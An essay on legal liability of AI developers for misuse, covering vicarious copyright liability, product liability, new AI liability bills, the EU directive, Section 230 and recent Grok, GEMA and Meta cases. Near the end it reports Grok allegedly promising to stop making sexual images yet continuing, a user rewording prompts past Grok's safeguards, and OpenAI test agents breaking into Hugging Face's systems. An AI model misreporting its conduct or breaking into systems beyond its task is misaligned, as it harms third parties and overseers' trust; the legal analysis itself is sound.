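Vicarious liability began with employers. A delivery firm pays when one of its drivers runs somebody over, even if it chose and trained the driver well. In copyright cases, courts later extended the idea to businesses that did not employ the wrongdoer. The leading case, from 1963, involved a chain of department stores in which an outside concessionaire sold bootleg records. As Judge Schroeder (1996) recounts in *Fonovisa Inc. v. Cherry Auction Inc*, the chain took 10 or 12 per cent of the concessionaire's receipts and could dismiss the concessionaire's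 staff whenever it liked. The chain was liable even though it did not know about the infringement.

The judges in 1963 could draw on two older groups of cases. Courts had declined to hold landlords liable for tenants who infringed copyright, because a landlord collects a fixed rent and doesn't supervise them. But they had held dance hall owners liable when bands played music without permission, because the owner controlled the hall and the audience paid to hear the band. The judges thought the chain was more like a dance hall, since it took a cut of every sale. They considered it fair to hold the chain liable because it could stop the sales and was making money from them.

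Schroeder applied the same reasoning to the Fresno swap meet. Its operator had control because it could throw out any vendor for any reason. The operator objected that it earned no commission on the pirated recordings, only a low daily rent. Schroeder answered that the recordings were a "draw", because people who came for cheap music also paid for admission, parking and food.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit extended the doctrine to an online service in *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001). Napster's users kept their music on their own computers, while its servers held a searchable index of the file names. Its website reserved the right to close any account "with or without cause", which the court treated as evidence of control. For profit, it was enough that Napster's future revenue depended on attracting more users and that more music attracted them, even if the company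 had not yet made a profit.

The court also held that *Sony*, the video recorder case, gave Napster no defence to the vicarious liability claim. A product's lawful uses can defeat contributory liability, but they are irrelevant to vicarious liability. A developer facing a vicarious claim therefore could not defend itself by pointing to its model's lawful uses.

The court added that a company with the right to police its service must use that right "to its fullest extent". Napster could not read the music files, so its duty covered only the index of file names. Those names might be misspelt, but they had to be roughly right for users to find songs. This limit makes the doctrine a little less strict than it sounds. A developer could be liable without knowing of the misuse, but it might escape liability if it had already done everything its systems allowed.

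### Cox's monthly fees

The jury that awarded $1 billion against Cox found it both vicariously and contributorily liable. In *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit threw out the finding of vicarious liability because Cox had not profited from the infringement.

An employee of Cox, an internet provider, suggested giving a repeat infringer one more chance and noted that he paid $317.63 a month. The trial judge thought this showed a financial interest in the infringement. The appeals court thought it showed only an interest in selling internet access, because subscribers paid a flat fee and Cox would have collected the same money if all of them had stopped infringing.

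The record companies also argued that the chance to infringe must have attracted customers, because file sharing made up about 13% of the traffic on Cox's network and nearly all of it was infringing. The court replied that people need the internet for many reasons, and that nobody had shown that a single subscriber chose Cox because it was lenient. The companies also showed that subscribers with 20 or more notices paid more on average than those with one or two. But those subscribers might have bought faster connections to stream films lawfully or to serve a large household. The court decided the case on profit, so it never ruled on whether Cox could supervise its subscribers.

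The federal government agreed with this result. In their May 2025 *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, Sauer, Roth and colleagues compared Cox to a landlord who doesn't evict a tenant because he would lose money. They added that a dance hall may have to answer for the musicians it hires, but it doesn't follow that it must answer for customers who record the concert on their phones.

The Supreme Court refused to hear the record companies' appeal on this point, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so the Fourth Circuit's ruling stands. The refusal doesn't mean the Court agreed with the ruling, and courts elsewhere remain free to disagree. They may also struggle to apply it. The Fourth Circuit said the benefit "must flow directly" from the infringement, and the law professor Eric Goldman wrote in *Internet Access Providers Can Be Contributorily Liable for Subscribers' Infringements*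 that he had "no idea" what that phrase means.

### How people pay for a model

A flat monthly subscription to a chatbot looks much like Cox's fee, because the developer collects the same amount whether or not the subscriber uses the model to write phishing emails. Victims would have to show that the chance to misuse the model attracted customers, which is hard when most people clearly subscribe for other reasons.

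The Fourth Circuit asked, in effect, whether Cox would have earned less if the wrongdoing stopped, and it would not have. A developer that charges per use, say ten cents a minute for a voice model, would earn less because it collects fees on every fraudulent call. The developer could reply that it charges honest callers the same rate and has no preference between them. But the department stores in the 1963 case were held liable even though they took the same percentage on lawful records as on bootlegs.

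A developer that charges ten cents a minute receives $2 for a twenty-minute call that costs a victim $50,000. Vicarious liability still covers the victim's whole loss, because it requires the developer to profit but does not limit damages to the amount of that profit. Judges may hesitate to shift such large losses to developers that earn so little from the calls, particularly if a developer's price barely covers its computing costs.

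A narrower service is more exposed to liability. If many people pay for an image generator because it will undress strangers in photos, that feature is a draw, as the pirated music was in Fresno. xAI may have made a financial interest easier to prove when it told Grok users in January that only paying subscribers could generate images, but a victim would still need evidence of why people subscribed.

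One court has considered the question for a language model. The music publishers suing Anthropic alleged that it was paid both when users asked Claude for the publishers' lyrics and when Claude produced them, and that the lyrics helped draw customers. In its *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found these allegations sufficient for the claim to continue. Anthropic had disputed only the financial interest, so the court did not examine control.

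The allegation about payment is the stronger of the two, but few people can have signed up to Claude for song lyrics, which are free on many websites. The publishers' theory that the lyrics made the whole model more valuable would also apply to almost any text in its training data. No court will test either allegation soon, because the publishers have dropped the claim. Wieduwilt reports in *Music publishers drop vicarious claim against Anthropic after Cox ruling* that they can bring it again in the newer of their two lawsuits but not in the older one. He attributes their decision to *Cox*. That is a little odd, since the Supreme Court ruled only on contributory liability, and the studios suing Midjourney have kept their vicarious claim.

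Control should be easier to prove against a developer than against an internet provider. The law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* that providers cannot directly control how subscribers use their connections. A developer that hosts its model can refuse individual requests. If it has reserved the right to close accounts, it has at least as much control as Napster had.

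Outside copyright, though, vicarious liability is much narrower. The court in the Hard Rock Cafe case refused to apply the copyright version to trademarks, where the victim must show something closer to a partnership between the business and the wrongdoer. In fraud cases, courts mostly confine vicarious liability to employers, partners and others whose agents were acting on their behalf. A fraudster who uses a model does not act on the developer's behalf. He resembles an employer more than the developer does, because he gives the orders and the model carries them out.

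### Goods that other people sell on Amazon

Product liability doesn't depend on supervising anyone. In most states, someone injured by a defective product can sue the manufacturer, the distributor and the shop, even if the shop couldn't have spotted the defect. Amazon has argued that it is none of these when an outside merchant sells through its site, and courts have disagreed about whether that is right.

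In *Oberdorf v. Amazon* (2019), the ring on a dog collar broke while Heather Oberdorf was walking her dog, and the retractable lead sprang back and blinded her in one eye. The merchant that sold the collar through Amazon, The Furry Gang, had disappeared. A federal appeals court applying Pennsylvania law held by two votes to one that Amazon could be liable as a seller. The majority reasoned that Amazon was the only business from which the victim could seek compensation, that liability would encourage it to remove unsafe goods, that it was better placed than shoppers to do so, and that it could spread the cost through its fees. The dissenting judge thought Amazon was not a seller because it had not transferred ownership or possession of the collar.

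The full court set the ruling aside the following month to rehear the case, and in 2020 it asked Pennsylvania's highest court what state law required. The parties settled before that court answered.

In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a replacement laptop battery exploded and badly burned Angela Bolger. The merchant was a Hong Kong company trading under another name. A California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable, whatever its role was called, because it had put itself between the merchant and the buyer. Amazon had listed the battery, stored it, taken the payment and shipped it in Amazon packaging. The next year, another California appeals court allowed a claim against Amazon over a hoverboard, even though the merchant had shipped it.

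The Supreme Court of Texas reached the opposite conclusion in *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021). A toddler suffered permanent injuries after swallowing a battery from a remote control that her family bought from an outside merchant. Amazon had stored and shipped this product too, but the Texas court had to interpret a state statute that defines a seller. It read the definition in light of older case law and concluded that a seller must give up title to the product at some point on its way to the buyer. Amazon had never owned the remote control, so it was not a seller.

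The California court considered Amazon's role in the sale, while the Texas court considered whether Amazon held title to the product. The Texas rule is easier to apply, because a business can find out in advance whether it holds title. Its drawback is that Amazon can run nearly the whole transaction and still avoid liability by leaving ownership with a merchant whom the victim may never find. The reasons in *Oberdorf* and *Bolger* apply rather well to AI developers, since they too are often the only solvent business a victim can reach. But in all three cases the product itself went wrong, and nobody had deliberately used it to harm the victim.

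### What makes a design defective

Product liability is less strict than its reputation suggests. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) traces that reputation to early lawsuits, which mostly involved products that differed from their intended design, such as a Coca-Cola bottle with a hairline crack that exploded in the customer's face. Courts made manufacturers pay for these *manufacturing defects* no matter how careful the factory had been. From the 1960s, victims increasingly sued over *design defects*, where the design itself was at fault, or over missing warnings.

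Strict liability made less sense for designs, because almost any product could be safer if it were slower, heavier or more expensive. Most American courts now weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, and some also require the victim to identify a reasonable alternative design. Specialists can miss the difference. The policy writer Dean Ball, for example, had to correct an essay that treated design defects as a matter of strict liability.

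For a missing filter, this test gives much the same answer as negligence. In the earlier example of 10 million calls a month, a developer that left out a filter worth its cost was careless, and the same arithmetic makes its model defective. The victim's main advantage is that she can focus on the product without having to establish what the engineers knew or did. She can also sue businesses further down the chain that sold the defective product, even if they were not at fault.

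A victim might try to avoid the weighing by alleging a manufacturing defect. Suppose the developer trained its voice model to refuse to impersonate banks, and it refuses 999 times out of 1,000 but agrees once. The victim could argue that this one response departed from the blueprint, like the cracked bottle. The developer would answer that every customer gets the same model, including its occasional failures, so any defect is in the design. The developer's argument is probably stronger, but if a court accepted the victim's, developers would be liable for failed safeguards even without fault.

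### Laws written with AI in mind

In September 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products by statute. It would create a federal right to sue developers for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises and unreasonably dangerous defects. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. As introduced, the bill counts financial and reputational injury as harm, which is unusually broad for product liability.

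In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill for state legislatures, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. The bill would treat the most capable general-purpose models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It would cover only models that can work across at least two areas of human thought and could, without meaningful human control, cause death, serious injury or major disruption to infrastructure. A voice model that did a single well-defined task would be excluded. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

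The bill's most important provision for misuse concerns *substantial alteration*. A developer no longer counts as the manufacturer if somebody else changed the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that change caused the harm. The developer has to prove both points. Substantial alteration does not include routine fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) or any modification that the developer should have known its release would make possible.

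For open-weight models, that last exclusion takes away most of the protection. Developers know that people can remove a published model's safety training fairly cheaply, so they could hardly call the removal unforeseeable. The developer of an open-weight model usually escapes liability under the other three views, but under this bill it would remain the manufacturer.

The developer would not automatically have to pay, because the victim must still prove a defect. Under the bill, courts would consider whether the developer tested the model before release, monitored it afterwards, and built safeguards "reasonably robust" against users who try to bypass them or train them away. Most of this is the language of reasonable care. But following the state of the art would not be a complete defence, and if a developer failed to produce its safety records, a court could assume that they contained evidence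 against it. If nobody yet knows how to make safeguards that survive fine-tuning, a court might decide that the only safe design was not to publish the weights. If a legislature wants that result, it should write it explicitly into the law.

The European Union has already legislated. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product liability rules and explicitly covers software, whether it runs on the customer's device or the supplier's computers. Free and open-source software is exempt only if its makers supply it outside commercial activity. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date. If a country misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company and would have to use existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive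 as far as they can.

A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, its ability to keep learning, and any safety rules on cybersecurity. A manufacturer that still controls its software through updates remains responsible for defects that arise after the sale. The preamble treats misuse as foreseeable use only if it is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and deliberate fraud does not fit that description well. A fraud victim would do better to argue that the public is entitled to expect a voice model not to help strangers defraud people. The directive does not excuse a manufacturer merely because a third party's act contributed to the harm, but the victim must still prove that the product was defective.

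The directive also deals with the problem in *Oberdorf* and *Bolger*. If no manufacturer, importer or authorised representative is in the EU, a company that stores and dispatches the goods can be liable instead. A marketplace can also be liable if shoppers would reasonably think it was the seller and it does not promptly identify a responsible business.

Its list of harms covers only death and physical injury, medically recognised harm to mental health, damage to private property, and the loss of data that the victim did not use for work. It leaves out purely financial loss and invasion of privacy by itself, so most of the harm that AI-assisted fraudsters do is not covered.

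### The case for making developers pay anyway

Supporters of liability without fault argue that when a fraudster has no money, the developer should bear the victim's loss, because it can insure against the loss or spread it across millions of customers, while a pensioner cannot. Sharkey traces this reasoning to the age of mass production, when courts noticed that the public could not see inside factories. The point is at least as strong for AI, because developers hold nearly all the information about how they trained and tested their models, and a victim who must prove carelessness has to get that information from them.

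The rule also changes prices. In the earlier example, the reasonable filter stopped half the fraud and left 50 victims a month, who lost $1 million in total. A careful developer would owe them nothing under negligence but the full $1 million under strict liability, or ten cents for each of its 10 million calls. It would still install the filter, which costs $300,000 and saves it $1 million in liability. It would also keep looking for something better, whereas a negligence rule gives it no reason to do more than a court would consider reasonable.

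Liability without fault would also end disputes over knowledge, such as whether a letter was specific enough or whether an employee's suspicion amounted to knowledge. If a developer pays whether or not it knew about the misuse, a detection system can only save it money and can't be used against it the way Anthropic's guardrails were.

Sharkey adds that lawsuits reveal information. American regulators have limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs on the market, and lawsuits against manufacturers have uncovered dangers that the approval process missed. She sees product liability for AI partly as a stopgap from which regulators would learn what to require. But she and Kenneth Abraham argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that product liability should govern only some uses of AI and some kinds of harm, with negligence, strict liability and special statutes governing others.

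Credit card law is a partial precedent. US federal law limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised charges to $50, and the card issuer normally bears much of the rest, whether or not it was careless. Issuers responded by investing heavily in fraud detection, and credit cards survived. But a card issuer has a contract with the person it protects, sees every payment, and can lose only a limited amount on each card. A developer whose model might help someone empty a stranger's savings account has none of these advantages.

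The argument from prices also has a weakness. When a car maker pays for crashes, the extra cost falls on people whose driving creates the risk. The ten cents a call would make dental surgeries that use the model only to confirm appointments pay for other people's fraud. A developer could reduce this unfairness by charging anonymous new accounts more than established businesses, which would also give it a reason to find out who its customers are. It could not do this for downloaded weights, which may earn it nothing.

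### Contracts instead of lawsuits

Ball would rather let the parties allocate the risk themselves. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he argues that software became the main source of American growth partly because developers could disclaim liability in their terms of service. He doubts that this protection will last, and he concedes that those who want more liability have a point. But he fears what lawsuits would do to the industry, and he dislikes tort law as a way of compensating people because it pays a few lucky plaintiffs a great deal.

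Ball instead proposes a contract for each commercial use of an AI agent, which AI systems acting for the two sides would negotiate in moments. A florist would get generous cover from the developer, and a hospital would get less. Legislators could set minimum terms, as they do for insurance policies. In return for taking part, developers would get protection from tort claims. Ball does not think the scheme would work for catastrophes such as an accidental pandemic, for which he suggests collective insurance or technical standards.

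This is sensible between a developer and the small company with the voice assistant, because both are businesses and can decide in advance who pays if the assistant books the wrong flights. But the pensioner never signed anything. A reader made this objection in the comments under the essay, pointing out that the main dispute is over what a developer at fault owes an injured stranger it has no contract with.

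Ball's contracts could include provisions to compensate outsiders, but it is unclear why companies would agree to generous ones. They will pay to protect outsiders if those outsiders could otherwise sue them, and the shield removes that threat. A legislature could make such cover compulsory, as states do with car insurance. That might work quite well, but the victim's protection would then come from the statute rather than the contract, and the scheme would be fairly close to the no-fault liability Ball set out to avoid.

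### When a working tool is abused

The deeper difficulty with product liability is that a model can be misused without malfunctioning. The laptop battery exploded when it should have supplied power, but the voice assistant made a clear and persuasive telephone call, as its makers designed it to do. Stabbing a neighbour with a kitchen knife doesn't make the knife defective, and making it too blunt to stab with would spoil it for cooking.

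Supporters reply that manufacturers have long had to plan for other people's bad behaviour. American courts expect car makers to design for collisions, including those caused by drunk drivers. In *Brookes v. Lyft*, which Sharkey describes, a pedestrian sued the ride-hailing company after one of its drivers hit him. He argued that the app was dangerous because drivers had to take their eyes off the road to answer its messages. A Florida court let him treat the app as a product, partly because Lyft was best placed to control the risk.

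Sharkey also relies on a 2019 Supreme Court case about turbines. The manufacturer had sold them without the asbestos parts that someone else later added, but the Court held that it could still have a duty to warn. She suggests that the maker of an image generator might likewise have to add safeguards once it learns that people are retraining its model on images of child abuse. But the turbines needed such parts to work, whereas a model works without being misused. The comparison supports a duty to respond to a known danger better than it supports liability for every misuse.

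None of the products in these examples is defective merely because someone misused it. Each defect depends on something the manufacturer could have done differently, such as using a stronger frame or a less distracting screen. Similarly, Grok could have refused to undress strangers. But when a fraudster uses a voice model to read out an ordinary-sounding request, there may be no design change that would stop the fraudster without also stopping a real bank. The victim then has no defect to point to, so product liability doesn't go as far as the view that control and profit are enough.

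A legislature could openly adopt strict liability by making developers pay for certain kinds of misuse without requiring a defect. That would give victims everything that supporters of this view promise them, but developers would also have to pay for crimes that no available design could prevent. For models that produce text or speech, the law would also face the constitutional objection in *Smith v. California*.

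### What the pensioner could recover

If the assistant had been singing copyrighted songs, their owner would have a good claim for vicarious liability. The developer could refuse requests and cut off the small company's access. Because it charged for every call, it would also have earned slightly less if the fraudulent calls had stopped, whereas Cox would have earned the same if its subscribers had stopped infringing. Neither the bank's letter nor the quality of the developer's filters would decide the case, unless the developer could show that it had already policed misuse as fully as it could.

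But the pensioner's claim is for fraud, so she would have to persuade a court to apply a copyright doctrine to a field where vicarious liability normally requires a relationship like employment. Few judges would be the first to do that in a case where the developer earned a couple of dollars.

For her product claim, she would need to identify a defect, such as the missing block on calls about "safe accounts". She would then face the same obstacle as in her negligence claim, because American product liability typically compensates injury and property damage, not lost savings. The Future of Life Institute's bill would probably not help, since it leaves that part of state law unchanged. The AI LEAD Act might, since it counts financial injury. In Europe, she could not recover the $50,000 under the new directive, but she could claim for depression caused by the fraud if a doctor had diagnosed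 it.

In the open-weight variant, the vicarious claim fails because the developer neither controls the calls nor earns money from them. The product claim is still possible in theory. If a state had passed the model bill and the developer's AI model was capable enough to be covered, the developer would count as the manufacturer even if the small company had removed the safety training. The plaintiff would have to show that a better design was possible for a model that users can change however they like.

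## Whether an AI model is like a marketplace, a seller or a product

Marketplace rules apply only when somebody else commits the wrong. eBay did not make the fake bracelets, and Cox did not copy the songs. If a developer itself commits the wrong each time its model answers an unlawful request, the victim does not have to prove that the developer encouraged the user, knew about him or profited from him. That would decide many copyright cases, because a company that makes an infringing copy is liable even if it meant no harm. It would decide fewer fraud cases, because fraud requires knowing, or at least not caring, that a statement is false, and a developer usually does not know what output its model is sending to a user's victim.

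Lawyers compare the developer of an AI model to a marketplace, a seller or a toolmaker. If the model is like a marketplace, the user is the seller and the developer is in eBay's position. If the developer is the seller, each answer is merchandise that the developer makes to order. If the model is a tool, like a video recorder or a kitchen knife, the user is to blame for misuse unless the design was defective.

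Lee and colleagues warn courts about metaphors "that provide too-easy answers", and their account of generative AI helps explain why. They divide the process into eight stages, from writing the books and songs that a model learns from to adjusting the finished system, and different companies may make the choices at each stage. The same developer can resemble a manufacturer when it trains a model and a shop when it answers a request.

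### Listings and answers

A hosted model and an online marketplace both serve millions of strangers automatically, most of them honest, and the company behind either one can close an account. The main difference is who creates the harmful content. An eBay seller photographs the bracelet, writes the description and sets the price, and eBay displays the result. The fraudster who targeted the pensioner may have typed one sentence, leaving the model to make up the security officer's name, his manner and his answers to her questions. But other fraudsters write the whole script themselves and use the model only to read it aloud.

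A model also usually has nothing like a listing to take down. Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator, sued xAI in January 2026 over sexualised images that Grok had made of her. According to Baldocchi's *Defective by Design*, she alleges that the chatbot told her it would stop and that many more images followed. Deleting the earlier images could not have prevented the later ones. xAI would have had to change which requests Grok accepts, which is closer to redesigning a product than to removing a listing.

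A fraudster who misuses an AI model is the developer's customer, whereas the wrongdoer on eBay is a seller. The developer is therefore more like the drug makers in *Inwood*, who supplied pharmacists, than the owner of a flea market. This difference matters less than it seems, because judges based the flea-market rule on *Inwood*, and suppliers and market owners can both stop dealing with a wrongdoer.

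Toolmakers usually cannot stop misuse of a product after they sell it, and a developer that publishes its model's weights is in a worse position than Sony was with its video recorders. The maker of a dangerous recorder could at least ask owners to return it. A developer can delete the weights from its own site and release a safer version, but copies already downloaded will still work, and their owners can pass them on. A developer that hosts its model supplies something new at every request, so it is more like a company that rents out a machine and also operates it.

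### Who makes the copy

American copyright law has dealt with a similar problem. Cablevision, a cable company, offered subscribers a video recorder that ran on its own computers instead of in their living rooms. Film and television companies sued it for making the copies. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the Second Circuit held that the subscriber made them, because he chose the programme and gave the command to record. The judges distinguished a machine that automatically carries out a customer's commands from a copy shop whose employee makes the copies for him.

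A model responds automatically, like Cablevision's recorder, but it can also fill in the details of a vague request, like the employee. Users choose what to copy when they ask a chatbot for the chorus of a particular song, but not when they ask an image generator for "a video game plumber" and get Nintendo's Mario.

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held OpenAI itself liable for song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced. GEMA, which collects licence fees for composers, lyricists and music publishers, had sued over nine songs. ChatGPT could reproduce their lyrics, sometimes with small changes, in response to simple requests, such as one for the chorus of the pop hit "Atemlos". OpenAI argued that the user was the maker of the output (PwC Deutschland, *LG München*, 2025), but the court rejected this argument.

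The court reasoned that OpenAI, as the operator, controlled the process. In lecture slides on the judgment, Förster (2026) explains that OpenAI determined what the model memorised, and the user's prompt merely triggered the copying. A user can take over that control by provoking the output, but Meese (2025) notes in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that simple prompts like GEMA's were not enough. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, pay damages and disclose the revenue earned from them. Each breach of the order could bring a fine of up to €250,000.

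The judgment against OpenAI is not final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court, and Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) confirmed in August that it was under appeal. The regional court that issued the judgment has also ruled against Suno, an AI music company. Suno argued that the outputs came mainly from GEMA's own prompts, but CMS reports that on 31 July 2026 the court largely ruled for GEMA and held that Suno infringed copyright by giving the songs to users. That case concerned six well-known works, and Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* says that "relatively simple prompts" were again enough.

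The Munich approach works well for memorised lyrics because, unlike most output, they are already in the model before anybody asks for them, and the court considers storing them there an infringement in itself. The approach is harder to apply when the model produces something new and the user supplies the unlawful purpose. The court's exception for provoked output also leaves open which output counts as provoked, and a case xAI has already brought illustrates the difficulty.

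In July 2026 xAI sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom it accuses of using Grok to turn ordinary photographs into sexual ones, including images of child abuse. In its complaint, xAI says that Grok refused his prompts and that he kept changing them to get round its safeguards. The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026) describes the case as apparently the first lawsuit by an AI company against a user over its own system's output. If the account is true, Harwood worked much harder for his output than GEMA did, and a court using the Munich test might well treat him as its maker. But if rewording his requests was enough to get past the safeguards, that is also evidence that they were weak, and his victims could sue xAI for that even if Harwood made the images.

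### Whose goods they appear to be

A marketplace can also become responsible by looking like the seller. In *L'Oréal v. eBay*, the EU's Court of Justice held that the merchants, not eBay, used L'Oréal's trademarks in their listings. The shoe designer Christian Louboutin later sued Amazon in Luxembourg and Brussels over outside merchants' advertisements for red-soled shoes, which he said infringed his trademark. In *Louboutin v. Amazon* (2022), the same court held that Amazon itself might be using the mark if a reasonably observant shopper would connect Amazon's own services with it, especially if Amazon appeared to be selling the shoes itself.

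The judges pointed to several of Amazon's practices that could give that impression. Amazon presented its own offers and other merchants' offers in the same way, put its logo on all of them, and stored and shipped merchants' goods. The judges left it to the national courts to apply the test. American judges had considered some of the same practices in *Oberdorf* and *Bolger*, but those cases concerned injuries from defective goods, and the judges did not ask what the shopper believed.

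Most chatbots would be hard to classify as neutral under this test. An answer from ChatGPT appears under OpenAI's brand and names no outside merchant. A deployer's customers see the deployer's name, so they would take the output to be the deployer's. The test is of little help to the pensioner, however, because it protects shoppers from confusion about whose goods they are buying, whereas she mistakenly thought her bank was calling.

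### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is the main American statute for misuse that does not involve copyright or trademarks. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. Both the user and the service can meet this definition, and a service has no protection for content it helped to develop. Section 230 does not cover federal intellectual property claims, so it played no part in *Tiffany* or *Cox*.

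Courts usually ask whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. Correcting the spelling of a defamatory post is not a material contribution. In a 2008 case, the Ninth Circuit denied protection to Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site that required users to state their sex and sexual orientation and used the answers to match them.

Marketplaces often avoid liability under this test. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over fraudulent apps in Google's Play Store, holding that Section 230 barred the claims. The plaintiffs, who may amend their complaint, said that Google had falsely advertised the store as safe while letting in apps for "pig butchering", in which a fraudster wins a victim's trust and then persuades the victim to invest.

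The closest ruling on AI output concerns Meta's advertising tools. On 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg decided two cases about fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's software had spread the advertisements to more people, and he held that Section 230 protected Meta. He refused that protection in *Bouck v. Meta*, where the plaintiffs alleged that a Meta tool called Advantage+ Creative had used generative AI to produce some of the false text and images. He wrote that the tool would not have produced the language without the scammers, "but that language is still the creation of Meta."

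Meta's alleged role in composing the advertisements also affected the negligence claim. A business usually has no duty to prevent strangers' crimes unless a special relationship exists. Judge Seeborg did not require one because Meta had allegedly done more than "sit idle" while fraudsters used its platforms. An AI developer whose model writes a fraudster's text would have trouble distinguishing its case from Meta's.

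But the judge in *Bouck* ruled only on the complaint. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter stress that he accepted its allegations as true and made no findings of fact. In June he dismissed the case because, if Meta had helped to write false statements that led people to buy shares, the lawsuit was about securities fraud, and a federal statute bars class actions that bring such claims under state law. A second judge followed him in two related cases in July. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, sees a familiar pattern in which the argument that gets a plaintiff past Section 230 then defeats the rest of the claim. The same could happen outside securities law, where a fraud victim who says that the developer wrote the false statement may have to show that the developer knew it was false.

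Those who favor protecting model output argue that a model only rearranges words other people supplied, in their prompts or in its training data. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* counters with law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also build sentences from words they have met before, which doesn't excuse them from defamation. Reason likewise treats the chatbot as the speaker. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer quoted by Fortune (2025), expects courts to extend Section 230 as far as they can, and notes that some judges have protected companies whose algorithms were "content neutral". A Senate bill that would have denied AI companies this protection failed after Senator Ted Cruz objected.

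Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts' growing reluctance, at least before trial, to protect companies whose AI tools allegedly contributed to unlawful content. The wording of Section 230 supports the courts, since being responsible "in part" for the content is enough to lose protection. Protection remains plausible where the user dictates every word and the model only reads the text out. The hard cases are in between, such as when a user writes a clumsy false claim and has the model make it persuasive.

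One service can fall on both sides of the test. Lawfare gives the example of X, which displays posts written by users and also generates its own answers when they ask Grok whether a post is true. Similarly, when somebody tells Grok to undress a woman in a photograph that came from a user, the model generates the edited picture.

Three teenagers in Tennessee are suing xAI over such pictures, and Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, expects their case to test Section 230. A separate class action by women is continuing after a judge refused to pause it or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). A binding answer may still take years. The Ninth Circuit (2026) held in August that Meta could not immediately appeal a judge's refusal to apply Section 230. A developer in the western states that loses on Section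 230 would generally have to wait until the end of the case to appeal, and many cases settle before then.

St. Clair has also pleaded that Grok is a defective product, which makes it less important whether xAI or the user was the speaker.

Legislators have not settled on one comparison either. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes individuals and requires platforms to remove intimate images on request. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, would let victims claim $150,000 to $250,000 from the people who make or share such images. Minnesota's ban on nudification instead applies to the company that offers the tool. In its complaint, quoted by MPR News (2026), xAI objects that the ban punishes platforms for "assisting in the creation" of lawful speech. The trial judge refused to suspend the ban, but CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*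 reports that an appeals court has put it on hold.

xAI's choice of words is understandable. If the pictures are the user's speech and the company only assists, it can invoke both the First Amendment and Section 230. A developer that claims the output as its own speech strengthens its free speech argument but undermines the claim that somebody else provided the content.

### Sites that host other people's models

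Some websites are marketplaces for models, although many are free. On Hugging Face, anyone can upload a model for others to download. Civitai specialises in image models, including small add-on files that teach a model a style or a face. An uploader who trains such a file on photographs of an actress, so that others can make sexual pictures of her, is much like a seller of counterfeits. The file exists before anyone downloads it and has its own page, which the actress can find and report. The site can then delete the file and ban the uploader.

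Notice and removal procedures fit sites that host AI models with almost no adjustment. A notice under the Digital Services Act can give the address of the model's page. If other courts accept the Munich court's view that a model can contain copies of songs, a copyright owner could also send an ordinary American takedown notice. Sites can also act without a complaint. In 2025, after pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models made to depict real people.

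Treating a site that hosts AI models like a marketplace raises two complications. First, nobody can tell what a model does by looking at a file of numbers, whereas a visitor to a flea market can guess from a $15 price that a pair of Ray-Bans is fake. If the model's description looks innocent, the site has to run the model to find out what it does. Second, removing the file does not retrieve the copies people have already downloaded.

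A hosting site can also lose its position as an intermediary by helping to make or run what it hosts. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) discusses a government lawsuit against EZ Lynk, which it describes as a type of app store for software that customises vehicles. Some of that software switched off emissions controls. In 2025 the Second Circuit allowed the case to continue despite Section 230, because the government alleged that EZ Lynk had worked with the people who wrote the software. Civitai goes further when it lets visitors generate pictures on its own service with models that others have uploaded. It is a marketplace when visitors download those models, but when it generates the pictures itself it is in the same position as any company that runs a model.

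### When no user misuses anything

Hugging Face was also the victim in a case that the marketplace comparison does not fit. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions by themselves, when the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security, and accuses the company of misleading the public about how unsafe its products are.

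No customer asked for the attack, because OpenAI ran the agents for its own purposes. The result will therefore offer little guidance on developers' liability for their users' conduct.

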